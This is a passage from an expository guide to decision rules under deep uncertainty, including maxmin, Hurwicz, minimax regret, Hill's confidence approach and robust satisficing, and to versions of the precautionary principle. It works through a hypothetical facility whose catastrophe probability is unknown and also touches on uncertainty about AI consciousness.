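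The weight α describes the owner's attitude and is not meant as a probability. In a choice between running and stopping, however, it gives the same result as a single probability of about α/10. An owner who could not defend a probability of one in a thousand may therefore find it just as hard to defend an α of 1%.

Hurwicz's rule also ignores outcomes between the extremes. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better when markets are moderately imperfect. The rule ranks the two equally, and it could rank the other policy higher if that policy did slightly better at one extreme.

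### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between what an option delivers and what the best available option would have delivered. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if *p* is one in a million | Regret if *p* is one in ten | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Stop | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

The owner should therefore stop. But if the facility can operate at a fraction *x* of its full size, with both the benefit and the expected loss shrinking in proportion, a small operation does slightly better. Its largest regret is 0.999(1 − *x*) if the facility turns out to be safe and 99*x* if it turns out to be dangerous. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal:

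0.999(1 − *x*) = 99*x*, so *x* ≈ 0.01

Running the facility at 1% of full size lowers the largest regret from 0.999 to 0.989. The economist Charles Manski has recommended this kind of diversification for choices such as that between two medical treatments, where a planner can give each treatment to part of the population. At the facility, the improvement is so small that the cost of setting up a tiny plant could easily cancel it.

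The calculation also depends on the danger falling in proportion to the plant's size. That is plausible for a chemical store, where 1% of the stock might do about 1% of the damage, but not for a laboratory working with a contagious pathogen, where one escape can start the same epidemic whatever the laboratory's size. If a facility of any size has the same probability of causing the full loss of 1,000 units, running it at 1% is worth 0.01 − 1,000*p*. The break-even probability falls to one in 100,000, and the largest regret is 99.99, slightly worse than for the full-size facility. Starting small then brings the full danger for a hundredth of the benefit, so the owner should stop.

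Adding an option that the regret rule rejects can also change which of the other options it favours. Suppose the facility can't be scaled down, but somebody proposes building 100 identical ones, all with the same unknown probability of catastrophe. If they are safe, stopping would mean missing 99.9 units, so the largest regret from stopping rises to 99.9. The largest regret is 99 from running one facility and 9,900 from running 100. Adding the 100-facility plan therefore switches the rule's choice from stopping to running one facility.

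### Weighting the probabilities and adding caution

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. The owner puts a weight μ(*p*) on each probability in the set, as in ordinary averaging, but passes each expected value through a curve φ before adding them up:

value of an option = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(expected utility at *p*)

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using the mean probability. If it bends downwards, bad possibilities count for more.

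Suppose the owner thinks *p* is either one in a million or one in ten. If φ is a straight line, running is worthwhile when the weight on one in ten is below about 1%. With the curve φ(*v*) = −e^(−0.05*v*), that weight must be below about one in 2,900. If the owner instead spreads the weight evenly on the logarithmic scale, the mean already favours stopping, and extra caution can only strengthen that case.

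The model requires the weights that the owner and neighbour could not agree on. Hill also asks why someone who has such weights would not just use the average. A 20% chance of a 50% chance is a 10% chance, so treating the two differently looks like an arithmetic mistake. Marinacci replies that people may reasonably have one attitude to randomness in a well-understood process and another to their own ignorance of how the process works. Hill is not persuaded, because experts might be equally confident in their figures for both. The model seems most useful to an owner who can defend a set of weights but wants to add a margin of caution.

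### Matching confidence to the stakes

Hill's own proposal starts from another complaint about maxmin, which is that someone who knows nothing about an urn would have to judge a $1 bet on it by the same worst case as a $1 billion bet. Hill suggests that the more is at stake, the more confidence people should have in a belief before they act on it.

The approach replaces the single set of probabilities with several, one inside another. The smallest contains the owner's best estimates, in which they may have little confidence. Larger sets contain more probabilities, so they support fewer conclusions, but the owner can be more confident in them. Hill compares this to a scientific community in which leading scientists might agree on a fairly precise figure, while the whole profession agrees only on a much wider range. A claim that everyone accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the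 leaders accept.

The decision-maker then assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Hill calls this assignment *D* a "cautiousness coefficient". Finally, the decision-maker applies an existing rule to the chosen set. Under maxmin, the value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility over all *p* in *D*(*f*). The decision-maker can use the unanimity or Hurwicz rule in the same way.

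For the facility, the sets might look like this:

| Confidence | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Lowest expected value of running |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One in 10,000 to one in 2,000 | 0.5 units |
| Medium | One in 100,000 to one in 100 | −9 units |
| High | One in a million to one in ten | −99 units |

Suppose a colleague offers the owner $1 today in return for $1,000 if there is a catastrophe this year. The break-even probability is one in a thousand, the same as for running the facility. For such a small bet, the owner may be content to use the low-confidence set, and even at the highest probability in that set the bet has an expected value of 50 cents. Because running the facility puts a catastrophe at stake, the owner should use the high-confidence set for that decision and stop, even though the underlying beliefs are the same.

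The table also helps show that, to justify running, the owner needs evidence that brings the top of the high-confidence set below one in a thousand, which would make this a bounded risk. Lowering the best estimate from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000 would make no difference if the set still reached one in ten.

Under this approach, experts supply the sets and the decision-maker chooses how much confidence to require. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, applies it to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which already attach confidence levels to probabilities. The IPCC has high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide would "likely" (with a probability of at least 66%) eventually warm the world by between 2.5 and 4°C. It has only medium confidence that the warming would "very likely" (at least 90%) stay below 5°C. A planner who accepts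 medium confidence can therefore treat the chance of more than 5°C as at most 10%, while one who requires high confidence can only put it below about a third.

Two officials can accept the same sets of probabilities and still disagree about which to use. Hill regards this as a disagreement about values. His approach makes it explicit, whereas maxmin leaves it implicit in the choice of a single set.

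Hill argues that it can be rational to judge the same odds differently when the stakes change. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A cautious person might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, but much more than 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 on black. Hill shows that people whose prices vary with the stakes in this way cannot be led into a sure loss, as long as any price they accept at high stakes is also acceptable at low ones.

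The approach can also explain when to pass a decision on. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, uses the unanimity rule, so people lack a settled preference when their confidence does not match the stakes. *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence* proposes deferring the decision in exactly those cases. For the facility, that would be a reason to escalate, which would help if the director had better evidence or the authority to decide how much confidence the organisation requires.

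The hard part is choosing the confidence level. The theory does not specify how much confidence a loss of 1,000 units requires, so an owner who wants to run the facility could say that low confidence is enough. To guard against this, an organisation could fix the level for each size of loss before anyone sees the estimates. People may also mean different things by "high confidence", and Hill proposes a common scale to address this in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*.

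### Looking for an option that is good enough

Planners who work on deep uncertainty often use robust satisficing instead. They look for an option that performs acceptably across most plausible futures, even if it is the best in only a few. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND built this idea into a method, Robust Decision Making.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert used robust decision making to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of many energy users whose decisions affect the economy and one another. Some inputs had well-known values, but others had only a plausible range, so they used a search program to select 1,611 combinations of values. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most and measured how each policy's regret, its shortfall from the best available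 policy, changed as those five varied. The combination did better than the tax alone if users' preferences differed and either the technology got cheaper with use or users learned by trying it. In a full study, analysts then search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, improve the policy and run the analysis again.

This can be useful even to someone who rejects the decision rule. If the facility's worst results all involved a flood and a stuck valve together, the owner would know what to fix. But as a decision rule, robust satisficing needs a standard for "good enough" and a way to measure "most". One version, stated by Mogensen and Thorstad, is to choose the option that is good enough over the largest share of the set of probabilities. The table below measures shares on the logarithmic scale.

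| Standard | Share where running meets it | Share where stopping meets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of no more than 10 units | 81% | 100% | Stop |
| No expected loss | 60% | 100% | Stop |
| Expected gain of at least half a unit | 54% | 0% | Run |

Stopping can never produce a gain, so a standard that requires one guarantees that running wins. On an ordinary scale, running would meet the last standard over only 0.5% of the range and still win. An owner who uses this rule for a catastrophic risk should set the standard by the loss they must avoid rather than the profit they hope to make.

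Measuring shares has the same problem as averaging, because saying that an option does well at "more" of the probabilities seems to require weights on them, and anyone with such weights could calculate a mean. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest denying that any member of the set is the correct probability. The shares then measure how widely the set supports an option rather than how likely each member is to be right. They are unsure whether this works, partly because planners often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that there is a correct one. The suggestion works even less well when planners count futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one future will happen.

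Mogensen and Thorstad defend choosing an option that is good enough, rather than the one that is *best* over the largest share of the set, by comparing the choice to voting. If each probability is a voter who backs the best option under that probability, running the facility gets 60% of the votes on the logarithmic scale and stopping gets 40%. But if the owner splits "run" into two slightly different operating plans, each might get 30%, and stopping would win. Letting each voter approve every acceptable option avoids this.

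The protection works only if the standard is fixed. Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" as having little regret, and regret changes when someone adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. If an unpreventable runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, every choice would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

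They also note that little evidence exists on whether the method improves long-term decisions. The method is only a few decades old, and the policies it informs take longer than that to have their full effect.

### Objections to using a set

Some objections apply to almost any rule that uses a set of probabilities. One, from Elga, is that someone might turn down two bets on rain, offered one after the other, even though taking both guarantees $5. This need not happen to a maxmin player who looks ahead. Bet A alone has a worst expected value of −$5, but a player who already holds A will take B, because the two together guarantee $5. Knowing this, the player should take A. Under the unanimity rule, a player who holds A is free to refuse B, so they would need to plan to take both and stick to the plan.

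Another objection concerns dilation, where new information widens a set of probabilities whatever that information is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the owner's sight, so the owner puts the chance of heads at 1/2. The owner knows nothing about whether a valve is faulty, so the chance of a fault could be anything from 0 to 1. An inspector who knows both facts reports "match" if the coin is heads and the valve is faulty, or tails and the valve is sound, and "no match" otherwise. After "match", the coin is heads exactly when the valve is faulty, so the owner's chance of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. After "no match", the coin is heads exactly when the valve is sound, so the chance could again be anything from 0 to 1.

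Before the report, a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails is worth 50 cents. After either report, its worst-case expected value is a loss of $2, so a maxmin owner would refuse it. The owner would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to hear the report. This looks absurd because free information should not make anyone worse off.

One reply is that the wider set is accurate, because the report ties the coin to the valve and so turns a question with a known chance into one about something the owner doesn't understand. That explains the wider set but not why anyone should pay to avoid it. The owner can escape the problem here by agreeing to the bet before hearing the report.

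The same kind of conflict can make people abandon their own plans. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. In this game, a player wins if the ball drawn is yellow. Otherwise, the player learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3. But once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so a maxmin player who planned to bet on black switches to red.

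According to *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021), people who dislike unknown odds must give up either dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan they preferred at the start, or consequentialism, which means considering only what can still happen. The player could keep to the bet on black because it was part of a good plan, or expect to switch and allow for that from the start.

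Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from a poor definition of consistency. People plan for the contingencies they have in mind, so it is a mistake to test their plans against contingencies a theorist has fixed for them. Correcting the definition removes the conflict. On this analysis, people turn down information only if accepting it means losing other information they had expected to get. This answers the charge of irrationality but helps less with the practical problem, because the owner still has to foresee what an inspection might reveal. Writing down in advance which decision would follow each result makes a later change of plan easier to notice.

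The edge of the set is harder to defend, because evidence rarely rules a probability out strictly. As Hill notes, even a million draws from an urn, some black and some white, exclude only the possibilities that all the balls are black or all are white. Anyone who uses a narrower set has decided which remote possibilities to leave out. For the facility, someone chose to stop at one in ten.

How much this matters depends on the rule. If the top of the range were one in a hundred, maxmin would still favour stopping, but the highest acceptable α in Hurwicz's rule would rise from 1% to 10%, and so would the best size for a scaled-down facility. Maxmin is sensitive only near break-even. It favours stopping if the range ends at one in 900 and running if it ends at one in 1,100, but even at one in 900 the worst expected loss from running is only about a tenth of a unit. Hill's nested sets replace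 a single sharp boundary with several, which represents the limits of confidence more accurately, though the set that the owner finally uses still has a sharp boundary.

### Which rule to use

For the facility as it stands, the worst expected loss from running is about 100 times the largest expected gain, so most reasonable rules favour stopping. To justify running, the owner would have to make an unusual choice: give the worst case less than 1% of the weight, rely on low-confidence estimates despite the stakes, or adopt a standard that stopping cannot meet.

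The choice of rule matters more if the owner installs the safety system that cuts every probability tenfold, because the mean then falls just below break-even while the top of the range stays above it. The last column of the table excludes the system's cost.

| Rule | When it fits | Facility as it stands | With the safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | The owner can defend the weights | Stop | Run |
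| Maxmin | The worst case is credible and the owner can afford to give up the benefit | Stop | Stop |
| Hurwicz | The owner can justify a weight for the worst case | Run only if that weight is below 1% | Run only if it is below 10% |
| Minimax regret | The list of options is settled and missed benefits matter | Stop, or run at 1% of full size if the danger shrinks with it | Stop, or run at 10% on the same condition |
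| Smooth ambiguity | The owner can defend the weights but wants extra caution | Stop | Depends on how sharply φ bends |
| Confidence approach, with maxmin | Experts can rank their estimates by confidence and someone else sets the level required | Stop if the decision needs medium or high confidence | Stop if it needs high confidence |
| Robust satisficing | There is a clear limit on acceptable loss and the plan can still change | Stop if the standard is no expected loss | Stop on the same standard |

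## Deciding whether a precautionary principle applies

Governments seldom write maxmin or minimax regret into law, but many have adopted a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real or measured its likelihood. Supporters often cite asbestos, because by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the harm. The principle has many versions, and the facility's owner could satisfy some while breaking others.

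### The parts of a precautionary principle

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the principle share three elements, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a tripod. If a threat meets a harm condition and the evidence for it meets a knowledge condition, someone should take a stated precaution. Each element can be strict or loose. The harm condition might cover any injury to health or only a mass disaster, the knowledge condition might require a plausible suspicion or near-proof, and the precaution might be a warning label or a ban.

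The harm condition is hard to write because the number of deaths alone doesn't determine what people call a catastrophe. Few people would call the 552 road deaths in Austria in 2010 a catastrophe, but the train accident at Kaprun, which killed 155, led to two days of national mourning. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares several definitions that might explain the difference. Under one, a catastrophe is any outcome whose value falls below a set threshold. Whether 155 road deaths qualify then depends on whether they count as one outcome, for example because a single decision to raise the speed limit caused them. Under another, a catastrophe must be so great and sudden that it seems to break with the events before it. The loss of 1,000 units at the facility would happen all at once and should meet both definitions. A slow leak that did the same damage over a century would fail the second,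 and might fail the first if each year's damage counted as a separate outcome.

### Three official texts

Governments adopted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread statement in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials guidelines for applying the principle.

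| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect may be partly unproven | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent prove its case |
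| European Commission | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Scientists have identified a danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | Decide whether to act, then choose proportionate measures that are open to review |

The facility falls under all three if a catastrophe there would seriously damage the environment. The owner's obligations then vary a good deal.

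Principle 15 is the weakest. It stops a government from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but the government can still reject a measure as too expensive. Suppose the safety system that cuts every probability tenfold costs 0.1 units a year. It prevents 900 × *p* units of expected loss a year, so it pays for itself if *p* is above about one in 9,000. At one in a million it saves less than a thousandth of a unit a year, and at one in ten it saves 90 units. Because *p* is unknown, the owner can't tell whether the system is "cost-effective", as Principle 15 requires.

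Under the Wingspread statement, the owner has to make the case for running the facility. This usually means proving safety to a set standard, though the statement does not give one. Critics sometimes take it to mean proving safety with absolute certainty, which would stop almost everything. If the standard were the break-even probability, the owner would have to show that the risk was below one in a thousand, and the present evidence is not enough to show that. The statement also calls for an open process that includes the people who might be affected, and for examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

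The Commission's guidelines begin with a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, which need not produce a number. Officials should also consider a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible. Deciding to do nothing can be a legitimate response, as can funding research or warning the public. If officials do impose measures, these should:

- be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, without aiming for zero risk
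- treat comparable cases alike
- be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas
- follow from an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- be open to review as the science develops.

The examination of costs and benefits covers economic analysis, where feasible, and other matters such as public acceptance. It gives public health more weight than money.

Suppose officials will tolerate a yearly probability of catastrophe up to one in a thousand. The safety system leaves the top of the range at one in a hundred, so only closing the facility provides that level of protection. But if engineers could cut every probability a hundredfold, closure would be disproportionate, because a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well.

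Under the Commission's approach, who bears the burden of proof depends partly on whether a product needs prior approval. European law treats products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until companies have done the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that need no prior approval, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Officials can shift that burden to the producer case by case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule. The owner's position would therefore depend partly on whether facilities of this type need a licence.

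### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "core precautionary principle" is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. Without these conditions, the rule would absurdly require the owner to close the facility even if the probability of catastrophe were known to be one in a trillion, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

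| Gardiner's condition | When the facility meets it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are very insecure | The range is a set of probabilities and nobody can defend weights on it |
| The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees | Giving up 1 unit a year is a minor loss |
| The options that caution rejects have unacceptable outcomes | The loss of 1,000 units would be intolerable |
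| The outcomes are realistic | Engineers can give credible reasons why the catastrophe might happen |

If all four conditions hold, the owner should stop. The first condition fails if an analyst can defend a probability distribution, in which case the owner can use the mean. The second fails if the facility makes a medicine that patients cannot get elsewhere, because closing it would be a disaster for them. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example that fits the conditions well.

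Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition as a claim about values: some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Anyone who accepts the facility's figures rejects that claim, because the facility counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, which slightly more than 1,000 units of benefit would outweigh. Someone who shares Aldred's view should object to that number before arguing about the probability.

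Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is redundant because treating the possible outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility gives the same advice wherever the principle applies, and also works elsewhere. But assuming equal probabilities because nobody knows the real ones creates an illusion of control. The owner would also have to choose the scale on which the probabilities are equal, and the mean depends heavily on that choice.

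### Steel's proportionality and Sunstein's catastrophe principle

Steel first requires that decision rules not treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. He then requires the precaution to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is *consistent* if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

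To apply the principle, the owner chooses a safety target, such as a yearly probability of catastrophe no higher than one in a thousand, and treats missing it as the harm. The owner then adopts the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the principle consistent. A scientifically plausible way of missing the target might be enough, in which case the principle would recommend closure. But suppose the facility also powers a region's hospitals, and closing it could plausibly cause an equally bad disaster. The principle would then recommend against closure as well, so the owner would have to require stronger evidence, perhaps a record of near misses, until the contradiction disappeared. If cutting the risk a hundredfold would cost less than the 1 unit a year lost by closing, the owner should make the cut and keep the facility running, because that is more efficient.

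The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of precaution in general but supports a version limited to catastrophes. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes three forms of Sunstein's principle. The mildest requires regulators to take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, and its size depends on its cost. The strictest calls for identifying the worst case and trying to eliminate it, which Sunstein thinks is only sometimes appropriate.

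With weights spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, all three formulations favour stopping the facility as it stands. Their recommendations differ once the owner installs the safety system, which lowers the mean expected loss to 0.87 units. If the cost of the system is ignored, the mildest formulation allows the facility to run. Under the second, the owner should stop if the margin of safety counts losses at more than about 15% above their expected value. Under the third, the owner should stop because the top of the range is still one in a hundred.

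### The charge that precaution forbids everything

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein argues that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. They require regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and whatever the cost, but regulation also creates such risks. Closing a potentially hazardous facility, for example, might put people out of work and damage their health, so the principle would forbid both running the facility and closing it.

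Defenders reply that few people hold such a strong version. Most formulations apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that in many of them regulators had not acted at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. The reply works for the facility if closing it would cost only 1 unit a year, but not for the facility that powers hospitals, because its owner has to compare two serious dangers.

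Sunstein also finds the weak versions trivial because, he says, nobody demands absolute proof before taking precautions. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many cases in which people argued against regulating a substance because there was no conclusive proof of harm, even though there was already some evidence of it.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a different argument, that a precautionary principle used as a decision rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of Peterson's more powerful theorem:

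- **Precaution:** if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely, choose the other option.
- **Trade-offs:** if a change makes a good outcome less likely relative to a merely acceptable one, some real reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
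- **Dominance:** do not prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Ordering:** be able to rank any two options, without cycles.

The conflict is mainly between the first two premises. Suppose one way of running the facility earns 3 units a year with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, and a slower way earns 2 units with a 0.2% chance. An owner who weighs benefits against expected losses will be indifferent, since each plan's expected loss equals its earnings. But if the 0.1 percentage point difference in risk is large enough to count, precaution requires the slower plan, and would still require it if the faster plan earned 300 units.

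Boyer-Kassem accepts that the theorem's conclusion follows from its premises but disputes the premises. The theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and some writers think precaution matters most when no such list exists, as with the effect of chlorofluorocarbons on the ozone layer. Supporters of this kind of precaution also deny the trade-off premise, which assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a higher risk of catastrophe.

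Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair plan has a 10% chance of killing the team, from a single kind of accident. Under a second plan, any of four accidents could kill them, each with a 5% chance, and no two can happen together. The second plan's total risk is 20%, twice that of the first, but under Peterson's version the team should choose it because 5% is less than 10%.

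Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer every objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by the objections. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved a similar result from much weaker premises, which don't require people to be able to compare every pair of outcomes or say which of any two events is more likely. The contradiction arises if, for even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also found it hard to reconcile precaution with accepting any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

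Stewart's result makes it hard to avoid the problem by saying that catastrophes and benefits can't be compared. An owner who uses a break-even probability accepts trade-offs between them, and so cannot also adopt Peterson's version of precaution. The owner can still follow the Commission's guidelines, because officials who examine costs and benefits may decide that a large enough benefit justifies some extra risk.

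Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The owner could first keep only the options that have the highest expected value at some probability in the set, and then choose cautiously among them. Running and stopping both pass the first step, and the cautious choice between them is to stop. If the evidence capped the probability at one in 2,000, only running would pass, so the owner would choose it without needing the second step.

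### How plausible a threat must be

Without a minimum standard of plausibility, anyone could block a project by inventing a disaster. The standard could be a probability below which officials ignore a threat, but it would have to depend on the stakes. If the cut-off were one in a hundred, officials would ignore a one in 200 chance of catastrophe at the facility, which carries an expected loss of 5 units a year. For a loss of 1,000 units, the cut-off must be no higher than one in a thousand.

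A number also helps little when nobody knows the probability. The philosopher David Resnik would ask whether there are scientific arguments for taking the threat seriously, such as a precedent, an analogy with something known or a good fit with existing theory. A threat can pass this test even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. An engineer who describes how a fault could spread through the facility has met the test, even without giving a probability.

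In Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, the evidence needed to justify a remedy depends on both the threat and the remedy. Less evidence is needed when the threat is more serious or the remedy is likely to produce new information. At the facility, a plausible mechanism of harm might justify a month of tests, but permanent closure would require stronger evidence.

Carter and Peterson raise a puzzle about doubtful evidence. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but there is only a 10% chance that the model is right. Multiplying the two gives 1%, so the more people doubt the model, the less likely the threat is to meet the standard. That seems backwards, since doubt about a model is often a reason for more caution.

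The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety reports helps here because it adds the chance of a catastrophe if the model is wrong, which multiplying alone leaves out.

The owner should also check whether the estimate already includes some caution. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. The European Commission treats this caution as part of the scientific assessment, separate from the precautionary principle, and warns that piling up worst-case assumptions exaggerates the risk. If analysts chose a figure ten times too high at each of three steps and multiplied them, the top of the facility's range would be a thousand times too high, and an owner who judged by that worst case would be counting the same caution twice.

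### When nobody can say which side of the threshold a risk is on

The debate over whether AI systems could be conscious has produced a further objection to thresholds. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes precautions for the welfare of any being whose chance of sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that this does not help when margins of error are too wide to place a system confidently above or below the threshold. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether signs that work for animals apply to machines.

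Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland thinks this fails for a similar reason. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious and others do not share that confidence, so people cannot agree on which systems are uncertain cases.

The same objection applies to the facility, whose risk estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. A default of "stop unless shown safe" can help, because nobody has to determine which side the risk is on. The facility stops if its owner has not shown that the risk is below the threshold. But people still have to agree on what evidence would show that, and if they disagree about it as deeply as they do about consciousness, the default will not settle the dispute.

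McClelland's own solution is to ask an easier question, which is whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Researchers may be able to test for such states without solving the problem of consciousness. Sentience requires both consciousness and these states, so a system that lacks the states is not sentient, even if it is conscious. McClelland compares this to sharks, which cannot distinguish colours and so cannot experience them, even if they are conscious.

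The facility's owner could try the same approach. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a full storage tank and a fault that spreads unpredictably. Emptying the tank would rule out the catastrophe even if nobody understood the fault.

### Farber's proposals for regulators

American agencies often have to analyse the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. In 2022 they were still following guidance that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees this work, had issued in 2003. An agency could present several plausible scenarios without probabilities if scientists could not estimate them. Farber complained that the guidance did not explain how to construct or use the scenarios, and worried that agencies would give catastrophes little attention in their analysis because they could not quantify them.

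He proposed a standard framework for discussing such uncertainties, adapted from the rules for environmental impact statements, which many agencies and courts already knew. Within it, agencies could use more rigorous methods. One is robust decision making, and another is Hurwicz's weighting of the best and worst cases, which Farber reduces to three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
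2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

Farber likes this method because it needs only simple arithmetic and presents the value judgement to the officials who should make it. Suppose one model of a policy predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. An official who gives the worst case 70% of the weight would treat the harm as $7.3 billion, and a legislator or journalist could ask why the weight was 70%.

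The truth could, however, lie outside both models. Farber points out that models with completely different implications suggest that people do not understand the process. He therefore strongly emphasises how agencies construct scenarios. Good practice includes collecting people's judgements independently before pooling them, and examining the same data under different assumptions. Farber also suggests that agencies share standard scenarios where possible, so that people can compare results across regulations. He does not claim that any one method gives the right answer, but he wants agencies to explain which method they used and why.

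### What a principle can and cannot decide

A precautionary principle can decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody can prove that the facility's risk is above or below one in a thousand, so whether it runs depends on the default. The default also affects what people learn. Alessandra Arcuri notes that companies have a reason to gather evidence if they must show that an activity is safe, but may deliberately avoid gathering it if the law presumes safety. She would divide the burden of proof between opponents, who would provide some evidence of serious harm, and proponents, who would provide information about the activity.

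A principle cannot decide how much precaution to buy. Suppose the owner has three options:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Highest remaining probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Install the safety system | 0.1 units | One in a hundred |
| Rebuild the plant | 0.5 units | One in a thousand |
| Close the facility | 1 unit | Zero |

Steel's efficiency requirement is to choose the cheapest precaution that meets the safety target. That means installing the system for a target of one in a hundred, rebuilding for one in a thousand and closing for one in ten thousand. The principle does not set the target. The Commission calls choosing an acceptable level of risk "eminently political", because it depends on what the society exposed to the risk is willing to bear.

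## Setting a review interval, and when waiting or testing is better

People who cannot agree on whether a risk is acceptable often compromise by accepting it for now and reviewing it soon. American regulators did this with the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in 2001 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018. Accepting a risk for a short time can be just as bad a bet as accepting it for a long time, even though the shorter commitment seems cautious.

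Suppose the facility's owner cannot decide whether to accept the risk for a year, and accepts it for a month instead. A month of running brings a twelfth of the yearly benefit, or about 0.08 units. At the mean probability of 0.0087 a year, the expected loss also falls to a twelfth, from 8.7 units to about 0.72, so it is still almost nine times the benefit. If the owner renews the acceptance every month for a year, the facility runs the full year's risk.

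Short intervals also make it easy to compare a risk with the wrong threshold. The average probability of a catastrophe in a single month is about 0.0007. That is below one in a thousand, the break-even probability for a year's benefit, but well above one in 12,000, the break-even probability for a month's benefit. An organisation that applied one fixed threshold to every decision could make any risk look acceptable by choosing a short enough interval.

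A shorter interval improves the bet only if something changes before the review. Engineers might reduce the danger, for example by emptying a storage tank, or someone might learn something that could change the decision.

### What a quiet month teaches

The cheapest source of information is the facility's own record. To see how much it teaches, treat the range as a yearly accident rate *r* that stays constant. A facility with rate *r* gets through *t* years without an accident with probability e^(−*rt*). The owner multiplies the starting weight on each rate by this probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For weights spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from *a* to *b*, the new mean is

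mean after *t* quiet years = ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*r* ÷ ∫ (e^(−*rt*)/*r*) d*r*

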